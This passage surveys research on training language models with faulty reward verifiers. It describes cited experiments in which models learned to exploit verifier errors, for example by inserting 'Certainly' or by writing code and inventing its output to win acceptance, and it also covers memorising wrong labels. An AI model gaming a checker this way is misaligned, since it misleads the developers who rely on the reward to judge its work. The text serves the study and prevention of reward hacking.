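An outside verifier can cause the same trouble if it makes mistakes that a model can learn to trigger. Suppose a verifier accepts 1 percent of wrong rollouts. If the model solves a problem 25 percent of the time, 97 percent of accepted rollouts are right, but if it solves the problem 0.1 percent of the time, only 9 percent are. With eight rollouts on the harder problem, the verifier will usually accept none. Exploring more, with 1,000 rollouts, will produce about one correct solution, but the verifier will also accept about ten wrong ones and give them the same reward.

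In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect by corrupting a verifier for decimal sums. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B while recording both the corrupted reward and the true accuracy.

| Error added to the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a certain format | slower progress, similar final level |
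| Accepts answers close to the right one | early plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | early plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | collapse to nearly zero |

When the verifier rejected a format, the model learned to avoid it and then improved normally. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every rollout earned full reward by about update 50, so the reward no longer distinguished exact answers from close ones. With "Certainly", the model added the word and mostly kept reasoning correctly. With "python", it began writing code and inventing the output. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, and even a verifier that rarely made mistakes at first could cause a collapse.

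This explains why results on noisy rewards appear to conflict. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising the rates of random false acceptances and false rejections from 5 to 30 percent lowered the peak score on unit tests only from 0.892 to 0.869. Because the errors were random, the model could not learn to trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that the damage depends less on how often a verifier is wrong than on whether a model can find and reproduce the verifier's errors.

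A model can also earn reward by memorising wrong labels. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models on mathematics problems, some with corrupted answers. Training reward rose similarly however many labels were wrong, but the models did worse on new problems once at least half the labels were wrong.

In all these cases, researchers found the problem only by checking against something outside the training reward. Egashira and colleagues ran an exact verifier alongside the faulty one, and Qi and colleagues had exact puzzle solutions. Li and colleagues relied on a stronger model, which can also make mistakes. Shafayat and colleagues needed true answers for only 1 percent of the DAPO problems, or about 170, to stop training near peak performance. A developer who uses a model's own answers therefore still needs some reliable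 labels, but far fewer than ordinary training requires.

Choosing easier problems also helps. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, SRT improved for three passes without collapsing and roughly matched training with true answers on the full set. They could select those problems without the answer key, by measuring how strongly the model's answers agreed. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the accuracy of a model's own labels rose over three iterations as the model moved gradually to harder problems. Self-generated answers are thus most dependable on problems a model already solves fairly often, not on the ones it almost never solves, where exploration is most useful.
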